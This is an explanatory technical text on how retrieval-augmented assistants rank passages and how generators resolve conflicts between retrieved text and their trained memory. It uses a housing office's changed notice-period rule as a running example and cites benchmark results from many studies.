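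score = q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_d p_d

Here q is the query's embedding, p is the passage's, and d is the number of coordinates, or dimensions. Most systems scale every embedding to length 1, which keeps the score between −1 and 1.

The encoders learn from pairs of a query and a passage that answers it. Suppose a training batch contains 100 such pairs. For each query, its own passage counts as the right one and the other 99 count as wrong. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

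loss = −log [ exp(q · p⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(q · p / τ) ], with the sum running over all 100 passages

Here p⁺ is the right passage, and τ controls how much differences in score affect the loss. The loss falls when the right passage's score rises relative to the other passages' scores. This method, called contrastive training, specifies which texts should end up close together, but not which properties the coordinates should represent.

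The choice of wrong passages largely determines what the encoders learn to distinguish. If the other 99 passages are about football and cooking, the network can pick out the one on notice periods by topic alone. An encoder that was never trained to separate a 30-day rule from a 60-day rule may give the two nearly identical vectors. Developers therefore add "hard negatives", such as wrong passages that BM25 or the half-trained network ranks highly. Some of these are correct answers that nobody had labelled, and training then pushes them away from the query.

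### Passages that an approximate index skips

The simplest search computes the dot product for every passage in the store. For a housing office with 2,000 passages and 768-dimensional vectors, this takes about 1.5 million multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Larger stores take longer. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) found that searching 8.8 million passages took 924 milliseconds per query on an ordinary processor and about 6 on a graphics card.

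To save time, many systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which scores only some of the passages. One common method sorts the passages into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the query. Another links each passage to its neighbours and follows those links to passages closer to the query.

Suppose the "renter" passage is in a cluster made up mostly of passages about repairs. The tenant's question is closest to the clusters on eviction and deposits, so the program searches only those two. It never scores the "renter" passage, which might have ranked highest in the whole store. The tenant still gets five passages, and nothing in the results indicates that a better one exists.

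An inverted index also skips passages, but only those that contain none of the query's words, which anyone can check. A clustered index skips passages based on boundaries that have no meaning to a reader. The operator can measure how often this causes misses by comparing its results with those of an exact search on a sample of questions. Searching more clusters reduces misses but takes longer. A small office can avoid the problem by always using exact search.

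### Why the score gives no reason

A dot product is a sum, like a BM25 score, but the contribution of each coordinate doesn't explain the score, because it depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the passage is (0.8, 0.6). The score is 0.8, all from the first coordinate. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns the query into (0.71, 0.71) and the passage into (0.14, 0.99). The score is still 0.8, but the first coordinate now contributes 0.1 and the second contributes 0.7.

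Rotating all the embeddings in a store in this way would leave every ranking unchanged, so the contribution of any single coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Park and colleagues tested whether the coordinates mean anything. For each coordinate of a retriever called SimLM, they took nine passages with high values, added one that didn't belong, and asked a language model to find the odd one out. It succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The coordinates therefore carry some meaning, but they are a poor basis for an explanation.

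The score is easier to reproduce than a BM25 score in one respect, because it depends only on the two texts and the encoder and doesn't change when other documents are added to the store. As with SPLADE, though, the operator has to rerun the encoder to see how an edit changes the ranking.

### ColBERT and matches between tokens

ColBERT keeps a separate vector for each token instead of reducing a text to one. For every token in the query, it finds the most similar token in the passage, and then adds up these similarities:

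score = Σ max (q_i · p_j), with the sum over the query's tokens i and the maximum over the passage's tokens j

With invented numbers, the query "tenant eviction notice" and the "renter" passage might give:

| Query token | Best match in the passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| tenant | renter | 0.8 |
| eviction | notice | 0.6 |
| notice | notice | 0.9 |
| Total | | 2.3 |

An interface can display these matches, so the tenant can see that "renter" was matched to "tenant", which is more informative than a single number. Each vector also reflects the words around its token. This can help ColBERT distinguish "notice" in "notice period" from "notice" in "didn't notice a leak", but it also means that a displayed pair of words omits part of what produced the similarity. As with SPLADE's weights, a reader can check that the numbers add up to the total score, but can't check how the model produced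 an individual value such as the 0.8.

This method takes more storage, since a passage of 100 tokens needs 100 vectors. A later version, ColBERTv2, reduces the storage without losing accuracy by storing each vector as a small correction to one of a set of typical vectors. In the BEIR tests by Clavié and colleagues, a recent model of this kind, GTE-ModernColBERT, averaged 0.547, ahead of 0.521 for Nomic, a strong model that uses one vector per text.

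### A limit on what one vector can rank

Using one vector per text also restricts which groups of passages a search can return together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a retriever needs if every possible set of k passages is to be the top result for some query. They also required a clear gap: each passage in the set must score at least 2γ higher than any passage outside it. For a store of n passages, the number of dimensions d must then satisfy

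d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n,k) is the number of different sets of k passages that one can choose from n.

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the available space. Take two different sets, S and T. Some passage i is in S but not in T, and some passage j is in T but not in S. The query for S must score i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T must score j at least 2γ above i. A short calculation shows that two queries with such opposite rankings must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap.

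Since the query vectors have length 1, all these balls fit inside a large ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. There is one small ball for each of the C(n,k) sets, so C(n,k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of current models, each extra dimension multiplies the maximum number of sets by 11. The minimum dimensions are then:

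| Passages in the store | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000. The bound is therefore a problem only for very long result lists. For the housing office, with 2,000 passages and five results per question, the bound is 14 dimensions.

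In practice, vector search needs more dimensions than the bound suggests. Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without any text, in which a program could move the query and passage vectors freely until every pair of passages was the top two results for its query. For 100 passages, this took more than 18 dimensions, whereas the bound is 4. Extrapolating from these results, they estimate that 4,096 dimensions would be enough for all pairs from about 250 million passages, but this is very uncertain because they measured only up to 45 dimensions.

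We can infer little about ordinary queries from the bound, because it requires every combination of passages to be retrievable. A tenant is unlikely to ask a question whose answer combines the deposit rule and the opening hours of the bicycle shed. Weller and colleagues reply that such combinations are becoming more common, since people and search agents now issue queries with several conditions. One dataset includes the query "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", and an "or" can join any two topics. But they can't predict which kinds of combination will fail, and the theorem doesn't cover a search that is allowed a few mistakes.

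Without the required gap, about 2k dimensions are enough for a store of any size, though the construction needs unlimited numerical precision. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) analyses the same model of retrieval and concludes that the dimension needed for the best possible embedding quality grows only logarithmically with the size of the data. This fits the table, where a thousandfold larger store raises the minimum for k = 10 from 52 to 81.

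### LIMIT: a simple task that single vectors fail

To test real retrievers, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing just under 50 things that an invented person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "who likes X?", and each has exactly two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair in that group. A smaller version contains only these 46 documents. The table shows the percentage of correct documents that each retriever found among its top results.

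| Retriever | Vectors per text | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none (word matching) | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one per token | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | one | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embedding | one | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | one | 4.8 | 19.0 |

Promptriever was the best single-vector model on both versions. Qwen3 Embedding did much worse, although it had the highest BEIR average of the six single-vector models tested. A good average on standard benchmarks therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

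These results probably don't demonstrate the bound, because in the paper's own experiment freely moving vectors could solve the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, and Promptriever has 4,096. Training an embedding model on similar examples barely helped. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two independent studies which found that geometry is not the main cause of failure on LIMIT, and reports that dense retrievers often perform far below what the geometry of their document embeddings allows on realistic benchmarks too. A more likely cause is that one vector has to represent almost 50 unrelated likes, so each has little effect on the vector. The office's schedule of charges could have the same problem if it lists forty fees in one passage and a tenant asks about lost keys.

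BM25 does well because the query and the document use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below the scores of most single-vector models. Qwen3's score fell by 38.9%. The task is easy for a model that can read the query and the documents together. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro got every answer right when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt.

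The result for ColBERT is less settled. Clavié and colleagues also ran GTE-ModernColBERT on LIMIT, and its top 100 results included 87.2% of the correct documents, compared with 54.8% in Weller's test. They say their results reproduce the original ones and don't comment on the gap.

### Preferences that nobody chose

BM25 favours short passages, and the operator can see how strongly from its formula and adjust this with one setting. A dense retriever can have similar preferences without any setting that reveals them. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) tests for them by having a retriever score two versions of a document against the same question. The versions differ in a controlled way, so the difference in score shows which property the retriever favours. The study tested several biases, separately and in combination, and found that retrievers favour short documents, information near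 the beginning, and literal matches with the question's wording. These preferences can outweigh whether a document contains the answer.

In the housing office's store, a passage might consist only of the words "Notice periods for tenants: see below." It doesn't answer the question, but it is short, begins with the topic and repeats the question's words. A retriever with these biases could rank it above a passage that explains the complaints procedure for several sentences and gives the 60-day rule at the end. The operator can test for this on the office's own documents by moving the rule to the start of its passage and checking whether the score rises.

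*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrievers also have blind spots for specific entities (the people, places or things that a text is about). Simple classifiers could predict these blind spots, so an operator could in principle look for them before a user's search fails.

### Explaining a ranking with words

One way to explain a dense ranking is to imitate it with a method that people can read. Park and colleagues describe one such technique, *Explain Like I Am BM25* (Michael Llordes and co-authors, 2023). It searches for an "equivalent query", a list of words that makes a word-matching retriever return nearly the same ranking as the dense retriever. For "how long before they can kick me out", the equivalent query might be "landlord renter notice days".

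One can test the method's faithfulness by comparing the two ranked lists directly. But two retrievers can produce the same list for different reasons. The dense model may have ranked the "renter" passage first because the passage is short, while the equivalent query points to the words "renter" and "notice". The equivalent query omits any influence that words can't express, such as the position of a sentence. Park and colleagues similarly object that such a stand-in leaves the retriever's internal representations unexamined.

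### Splitting embeddings into features

Park and colleagues tried to explain the embedding itself with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that converts an embedding into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and approximately rebuilds the original from the few nonzero ones. They trained it on SimLM's embeddings of 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. For each feature, they gave a language model the 30 passages that activated it most and had the model generate a short description, such as "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960".

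To test whether the features preserve the ranking, they searched with the rebuilt embeddings instead of the originals. The table shows the results for different numbers of active features per text. The search score is the MS MARCO measure, which is based on the rank of the first relevant passage. The rank correlation would be 1 if the rebuilt embeddings put the results in exactly the original order. The last column repeats the odd-one-out test with features instead of raw coordinates.

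| Active features | Search score | Rank correlation with original | Odd one out found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.411 | | |
| 32 | 0.328 | 0.928 | 86% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 0.949 | 81% |
| 128 | 0.371 | 0.959 | 76% |

Features that are easier to interpret reproduce the search less faithfully. The written descriptions come from the version with 32 features, which loses a fifth of the search score. The rank correlation of 0.928 is high, but it covers a long list of results, and a RAG system passes only the first few to the generator. Small changes at the top can replace the passage the generator needed while hardly affecting the correlation. Agreement was also weaker on unfamiliar material, with a correlation of 0.806 on a set of medical questions.

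Park and colleagues then gave six graduate students the feature descriptions and asked them to predict which of two passages SimLM had ranked higher. The students were right for 90 to 94% of 600 pairs. But they also saw the passages themselves, and people can often guess which one a search engine would rank higher, so the result is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it first appears.

The features can still help diagnose a failure. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the correct passage, about viruses, out of the first 1,000. The query and the wrong passage shared a feature described as "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle". The correct passage strongly activated a feature for viruses that need host cells, but the query did not. This could show an operator that the retriever had failed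 to connect the question with viruses. However, the shared feature's description is odd, since the query mentions neither stress nor lifestyle. A description written from 30 passages may not fit another passage.

### Testing an explanation by erasing features

Features from a sparse autoencoder can also be too vague to explain a match. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a question about Karl Marx's account of profit matched a passage on surplus value. A baseline modelled on Park's method attributed the match partly to the feature "Detailed explanations of concepts", which would fit almost any textbook.

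Their system, Xetrieval, is designed to bring out more specific features. A language model first writes a summary, a statement of purpose, and a set of questions and answers for each training document. Small networks then learn to predict the embeddings of these three texts from the document's embedding. The explanation lists every feature active in both the query and at least one of the four document embeddings (the original and the three predictions).

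To test faithfulness, Cai and colleagues removed the selected features from the original document embedding and recomputed the retriever's score, which should fall if the features had contributed to it. The score fell on all seven datasets, and the average drop was larger than when they removed the same number of the baseline's features. Keeping only the selected features raised the score. Removing features that were active in the document but not shared with the query also raised it on average.

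This test is more direct than rebuilding the embedding because it changes the selected features and measures the effect on the retriever's similarity score. But it changes them as a group, so any single description in the list could still be irrelevant. A change in similarity also doesn't show whether the passage would have lost its place in the ranking.

A further doubt is that an explanation based on predicted embeddings may correctly describe why a passage is relevant without describing why the retriever ranked it where it did. In the Marx example, two of the three shared features that Xetrieval lists, including "Surplus value and capitalist profit", are inactive in the original document embedding. They appear only in the predicted embeddings, which the retriever never used. Cai and colleagues point out that an embedding can still have a component in the direction of an inactive feature,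 so removing it can affect the score. However, they also found that adding the predicted embeddings to the search improved its average accuracy, for one model from 61.5 to 64.2 out of 100, so the predictions bring out something that the original score did not fully use.

### Latent Terms: a readable ranker in place of the old one

Clavié and colleagues apply a sparse autoencoder at an earlier stage, to the vectors that a retriever computes for individual tokens before it combines them. Their method, Latent Terms, represents each token by 16 active features out of 32,768. It adds up each feature's values over the text, takes the square root, and runs BM25 on the results as if the features were words. The retriever's weights stay the same, and the autoencoder is trained only on ordinary web text.

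The new ranker is often as good as the old one or better. On BEIR, Latent Terms raised the average score of Contriever, an older retriever, from 0.415 to 0.474 and Nomic's from 0.521 to 0.526, but lowered GTE-ModernColBERT's from 0.547 to 0.500. The same method applied to BERT without retrieval training reached only 0.245, so the useful features evidently come from retrieval training.

These figures compare accuracy, but two equally accurate rankers can return different passages. Nomic's average is nearly unchanged, but its score rises from 0.813 to 0.885 on one fact-checking dataset and falls from 0.412 to 0.350 on another. On LIMIT, Contriever finds 5% of the correct documents in its top 100, while Latent Terms, built on the same network, finds 73%. A list of the features that led Latent Terms to a document can't explain why Contriever missed it.

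The LIMIT result shows where the information is lost. The token vectors still contain it, but Contriever loses access to it when it reduces them to one vector and compares that with the query. Developers can learn something about the design in general from this, but it doesn't explain to a tenant why a particular passage came first.

An office could avoid the question by using Latent Terms as its actual retriever. Every score would then be a BM25 sum over features, and the operator could print each feature's contribution. But a neural network would still determine which features a passage activates, and people or another model would have to label the features by reading examples. According to an automated classification that Clavié and colleagues checked by hand on a sample, about a third of the features stand for particular words and a tenth for narrow concepts such as buying. The rest stand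 for broad topics, such as ancient history or software development. The housing office might see from the printed sum that a passage ranked first because it concerns tenancy law, but the outdated guide with the 30-day rule concerns tenancy law too.

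## How the generator weighs passages against its own memory

Suppose the retriever has found the current guide, and the generator receives the passage with the 60-day rule. The model learned the 30-day rule in training, so the passage contradicts its parametric memory. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The assistant can respond in at least five ways:

1. It follows the passage and answers "60 days".
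2. It keeps to its memory and answers "30 days".
3. It blends the two into something like "30 days, or 60 for longer tenancies", a rule that appears in neither source.
4. It reports the conflict: "The current guide gives 60 days. Older material gives 30."
5. It declines to answer.

Here the tenant needs the first or fourth answer. But suppose the retriever had returned the outdated guide and the model's training data had included the new rule. The passage would then contain 30 days and the model's memory 60, so following the passage would be a mistake. In both cases the generator has two numbers and no direct way to tell which is current.

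### Early experiments, 2021 to 2025

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2021) introduced entity substitution, a widely used way to create conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. The method replaces the correct answer in a passage with another name of the same type, so that a passage about a film, for example, names the wrong director. If the model still gives the original name, the name must have come from memory, because the passage no longer contains it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) puts the share of such answers in that study at about 47% across seven models.

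Alex Mallen and co-authors (2023) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, to test which facts models can recall. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Models did well on popular subjects and badly on obscure ones, where retrieval helped most. For popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made answers worse, because a misleading passage displaced a correct memory. Mallen and co-authors therefore proposed retrieving only when the subject is obscure.

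Entity substitution can make a passage inconsistent, since the rest of it still describes the original person. Jian Xie and co-authors (2024) avoided this by having a language model write a whole passage supporting the false answer. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, models followed these passages about 96% of the time. When given one passage for each answer, they tended to follow the one that agreed with their memory. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between 47% and 96% to the coherence of the passages. This is plausible, but the two studies also tested different generations of models, and Jeripity Venkata's own experiments did not vary coherence.

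*ClashEval* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, 2024) tested models on more than 1,200 questions, with passages in which values such as drug dosages had been changed by small or large amounts. Leading models at the time replaced a correct answer with the passage's wrong one in more than 60% of cases. They did so less often when the changed value was far from the correct one, or when the model had assigned a high probability to its own first answer.

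*FaithEval* (2025) includes passages that contradict common knowledge and counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage, whereas ClashEval counts the same behaviour as an error. On this part of FaithEval, *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 63.6% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 55.9% for a Qwen model of similar size.

Most of the models in these studies are now obsolete, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

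### Recent models and wrong passages

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions. In the simplest version, a single false sentence came before the question, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. In another, the model first answered without any document, then received the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. A further version, run on 100 of the questions, included an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model adopted the false claim.

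| Model | False sentence only | After answering by itself | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

Without any added sentence, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct memory to override. But Jeripity Venkata looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly. In a version whose prompt also reminded the model of its answer, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false claim on 98% of the 279 questions it had got right. Claude switched on 93% of 234 and Llama on 57% of 221.

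Even after first answering on its own, GPT-5.5 adopted the false claim more often for obscure subjects, at 95% for the least popular third and 71% for the most popular third. Gemini's rate hardly changed, from 96% to 95%. DeepSeek's adoption rate of 53.4% makes it look more resistant than it was, because a quarter of these answers gave neither the false name nor its own earlier one.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger for a RAG system. A bare sentence before a question looks more like a fact supplied by the user than a retrieved document, and accepting it can be reasonable. The scoring searched answers for names, so it may have counted some answers as accepting the false name when they mentioned it to reject it. Dahal and Xiong found that such miscounting makes a large difference in tests of planted documents. But the effect of the instruction is too large for miscounting to explain.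 GPT-5.5 went from near-total acceptance to 6%, and an instruction to use only the document brought all five models to 100%.

An instruction doesn't always work so well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked each model the same question in several wordings and counted only consistent answers as its beliefs. They paired each belief with a passage that agreed with it, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. One belief was that a boulder from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible alternative was the pull of Mars's gravity, and the implausible one was a dance party.

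When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible one and 33.7% with a plausible one. The same instruction protected GPT-5.5 well in the other study. The difference may come more from the tests than from the models. Sun and colleagues used whole passages instead of a single sentence, and their questions came from datasets where two answers are defensible, so even a consistent memory may be easier to override. They also offered four answers to choose from, which shows the model the passage's claim a second time.

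GPT-5.2 also failed in the other direction. When Sun and colleagues told it to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. Evidently, a newer and larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself.

*IRB* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it reports that leading models keep to a correct memory when retrieval fails, and that reasoning models make fewer errors when this happens. But *IRB* counts retrieval as incorrect when the top five results don't include every passage with the needed evidence. Passages about the wrong topic usually give the generator no answer to follow, whereas an outdated guide gives it a specific wrong number. The housing office can therefore expect a good model to ignore a passage about bicycle sheds more reliably than a 30-day rule from 2024.

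### Why no fixed rule of deference works

An operator could tell the generator to always follow the passages. How well this works depends on how often the passages are right when they conflict with the generator's memory. Suppose there are 100 such conflicts, and in a well-kept store the passage is right in 95 of them and the memory in 5. Always following the passage then gives 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, including those where the retriever picked up an old guide. If the same assistant searches the open web, the passage might be right in only 50 of 100 conflicts, and the rule would do no better than choosing between passage and memory at random.

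The model's confidence in its memory is a useful tie-breaker for stable facts, but it can mislead when a fact has changed. A model that has read about a famous film thousands of times is probably right about the director. But the old notice period may have been on hundreds of web pages for years, while the new one has appeared on only a few. The model could then be most confident in the fact that the office is trying to correct.

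*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resisted contradicting passages most consistently on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata tested a similar measure, the number of edits to each subject's entry in the public database Wikidata, and found no effect. However, those questions were mostly about directors, authors and genres, which rarely change, so the edits probably reflect cleanup more than new facts. The first finding is more relevant to an office whose rules change, although it comes from older models.

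The right choice also depends on what the user asks. A tenant who asks what the 2024 guide said about notice should get "30 days", even from a model that has learned the new rule, but a tenant who asks whether the guide is still correct needs the new number. This is Sun and colleagues' main argument against treating deference to the passage as good in itself. Information about the passages, such as which version of the guide is in force, would settle most conflicts. If the office passes only the text to the generator, the generator has to choose without that information.

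### What happens inside the model

Huang and colleagues tried to find the parts of a model that bring its memory into an answer. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, for instance from the passage to the answer. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and earlier research suggests that it stores much of the model's factual knowledge. It computes

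FFN(x) = Σ a_j · v_j, with a_j = σ(k_j · x) and the sum running over the neurons j

Here x is the vector for the current token, and k_j is a pattern that neuron j learned in training. If x matches the pattern well, the activation a_j is large, and the neuron adds more of its vector v_j to the output. The function σ dampens or removes negative matches. For example, a neuron might match text about notice periods and add a vector that makes "30" more likely, although in practice many neurons contribute to a single fact.

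To find naturally occurring conflicts, Huang and colleagues asked a Llama 3 model each question five times without a passage. They kept the questions where at least three answers agreed, then had two other language models check whether the majority answer conflicted with a passage known to be correct. People agreed with these checks about 90% of the time.

They then measured the share of neurons in each layer that had a positive activation while the model produced an answer. In most layers, this share was about the same whether or not the answer conflicted with the passage. It was higher for conflicting answers in layers about 60 to 85% of the way through the model, or roughly layers 19 to 27 in a 32-layer model. The same pattern appeared in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion.

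Huang and colleagues call an answer unfaithful if the model gives it without seeing a passage and it conflicts with the correct passage. This weakens the comparison, because it separates wrong memories from right ones. The extra activity could partly reflect a wrong answer rather than the model disregarding a passage.

A more direct test is to change the activity. ParamMute multiplies the feed-forward activations in the eight layers with the largest difference by a number λ between 0 and 1. The default is 0, which switches these feed-forward parts off. This made the conflicting answers less probable, so the layers do contribute to them. The effect on answers that agreed with the passage is less clear, because one paragraph of the paper's appendix reports that they became more probable and another reports that they became slightly less probable.

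In a second step, Huang and colleagues trained the model further to answer from passages. Part of the training penalises this quantity whenever it is above zero:

γ − log P(answer | question, passage) + log P(answer | question)

The penalty disappears only when the correct answer is sufficiently more probable with the passage than without it. The required margin γ rises from 1 to 5 during training, and at 5 the answer must be at least e⁵ (about 148) times as probable with the passage. The model can achieve this partly by making correct answers improbable when there is no passage, so the training also weakens accurate memories.

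The next table gives average results on six sets of questions where the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. Some answers matched neither the passage nor the model's memory.

| Version of the model | Answer matches the passage (%) | Answer matches the memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Layers switched off, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training, all layers on | 69.5 | 7.0 |
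| Both (ParamMute) | 69.5 | 6.2 |

ParamMute trains the model and switches off some of its layers, which together cut the share of wrong answers recalled from memory by more than two fifths. Either step alone achieves most of this reduction. For a developer who is already training the model, switching off the layers lowers the share of remembered answers by a further 0.8 points and barely changes agreement with the passage.

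Switching off the layers also damages other abilities. On a set of school-level maths problems given without passages, the model with the layers switched off solved 9.9%, compared with 64.1% for a model with ordinary training. These layers evidently do more than recall facts. Setting λ back to 1 restored the score to 63.7%, so an operator can leave the layers on when a question comes without passages. But the experiment doesn't test questions that need both a passage and arithmetic, such as when a tenant asks for the last day of a 60-day notice given on 3 March. Switching off more layers makes agreement with the passage worse, with a sharp fall at ten.

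ParamMute did not always stop the model from answering from memory. Huang and colleagues read 50 of the remaining errors and found 11 in which the model had done so. For 8 of these 11 questions, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

Other researchers have looked for the switch in the attention part's units, called heads. Some heads seemed to promote the passage and others the memory. According to a study described in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), these heads can exchange roles when the degree of conflict between passage and memory changes slightly. Steering a single head is therefore unreliable, and a developer can't label one "memory" and treat its activity as a record of where the answer came from.

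### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. One version presents the passage as a statement by someone called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". This makes clear that the question is about the passage, not the world. The change requires no access to the model's weights, so an office can use it with any commercial model.

Context-aware decoding, which Weijia Shi and co-authors introduced in 2023, changes how the system picks each token. The model computes its scores for the next token, called logits, once with the passage and once without it. The system then combines them:

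score(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | passage, question) − α · logit(y | question)

Both logits also depend on the part of the answer already written, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Setting α to 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a larger α gives more weight to the tokens that the passage has made more likely.

Suppose the model gives "60" a logit of 2.0 and "30" a logit of 2.4 with the passage, and 0.5 and 3.0 without it. If these are the only candidates, ordinary decoding gives "60" a probability of 40%. With α at 0.5, "60" scores 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, and "30" scores 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.10. The probability of "60" rises to 66%, and the tenant gets the new rule. But if the passage is from the old guide and the model's memory contains the new rule, the logits for "60" and "30" are swapped, and the same calculation raises the probability of the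 outdated rule from 40% to 66%. The method also roughly doubles the computation and needs logits that many commercial services don't fully reveal.

Developers can also train a model on conflicts between passages and its memory. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), for instance, adds training examples with altered passages, in which the correct answer is whatever the passage contains. Huang and colleagues compared all these approaches using the same Llama 3 model. The altered passages in their comparison come from the question-answering part of ConFiQA, a test with deliberately false passages. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage, followed by the percentage that matched the memory. COIECD is a form of context-aware decoding that limits the contrast according to how uncertain the model is.

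| Method | Correct passages, wrong memory | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 63.4 / 10.9 | 26.2 / 38.5 |
| "In Bob's opinion" | 55.6 / 7.9 | 66.2 / 13.7 |
| Contrastive decoding (COIECD) | 62.8 / 10.3 | 71.7 / 15.3 |
| Training on conflicts (KAFT) | 69.2 / 6.9 | 82.0 / 5.6 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 / 6.2 | 81.2 / 3.7 |

Prompting and decoding methods appear to work well on altered passages but help little or not at all on correct ones. On correct passages, the "Bob" prompt reduced remembered answers, but it also reduced the share of answers that matched the passage by almost 8 points, so more answers matched neither. Training helped on both kinds of passage, but it requires access to the model's weights, and the office has to repeat it when it changes models, which makes the generator less convenient to replace.

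The right-hand column can also mislead, because its passages are false and the test rewards a model for repeating them. An operator who picks the highest-scoring method there gets the one that most readily accepts a planted document. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) similarly criticizes current methods for leaning towards either the passage or the memory without adapting to the case. *D2-RAG* (2026) tries to adapt by adjusting the contrast in decoding to how useful the retrieved passages seem. It reports large gains on medical questions, but the result depends on the estimate of usefulness, and a well-written outdated guide would probably look useful.

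*FaithfulRAG* (2025) compares the two sources fact by fact. The model first writes down what it remembers about the question. The system matches these facts with the relevant parts of the passages, and the model reasons about any disagreement before it answers. For the tenant's question, an intermediate step might list "memory: 30 days" next to "guide: 60 days". The operator could store this list and show it to the tenant, which none of the methods in the table allows. But the extra steps take time and computation, and the list is itself text that the model generated.

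Such a list can be wrong because the model's memory also affects the comparison. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) examines cases where a model, asked to split a text into separate claims, adds remembered content that contradicts the text. A model that made this mistake and wrote "30 days" under the heading "guide" would hide the conflict it was supposed to find. Sun and colleagues found a related problem when GPT-4o graded answers against a reference. In their example, an answer correctly repeated a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

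Models also still report conflicts imperfectly when given both sides. Sun and colleagues gave each model one passage that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it, and expected an answer that presented both views. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradicting passage was plausible, about the same as two much smaller open models. An office that wants conflicts reported should test a model on the office's own pairs of old and new guides before relying on it.

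### Declining when the passages are insufficient

Sometimes the passages don't contain the answer, and the generator has only its memory to draw on. *Sufficient Context*, by Hailey Joren and co-authors, calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. A language model can judge this without being given the correct answer. The system can then combine that judgement with an estimate of the generator's confidence and decline questions where an error is likely. According to tianpan.co's *RAG's Dirty Secret* (2026), work at Google on this kind of selective answering increased the proportion of correct responses among the questions answered by 2 to 10%. Part of this gain comes from answering fewer questions, so the figure doesn't mean that the system helped more users.

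How often a system declines to answer depends heavily on the policy its developers chose. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) includes trials in which the knowledge store had a deliberate gap. Google's Gemini system answered in 53 of 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. Users of a general assistant may want it to answer from memory, but if a housing office has promised answers from its own documents, an answer from memory breaks that promise even if it is correct.

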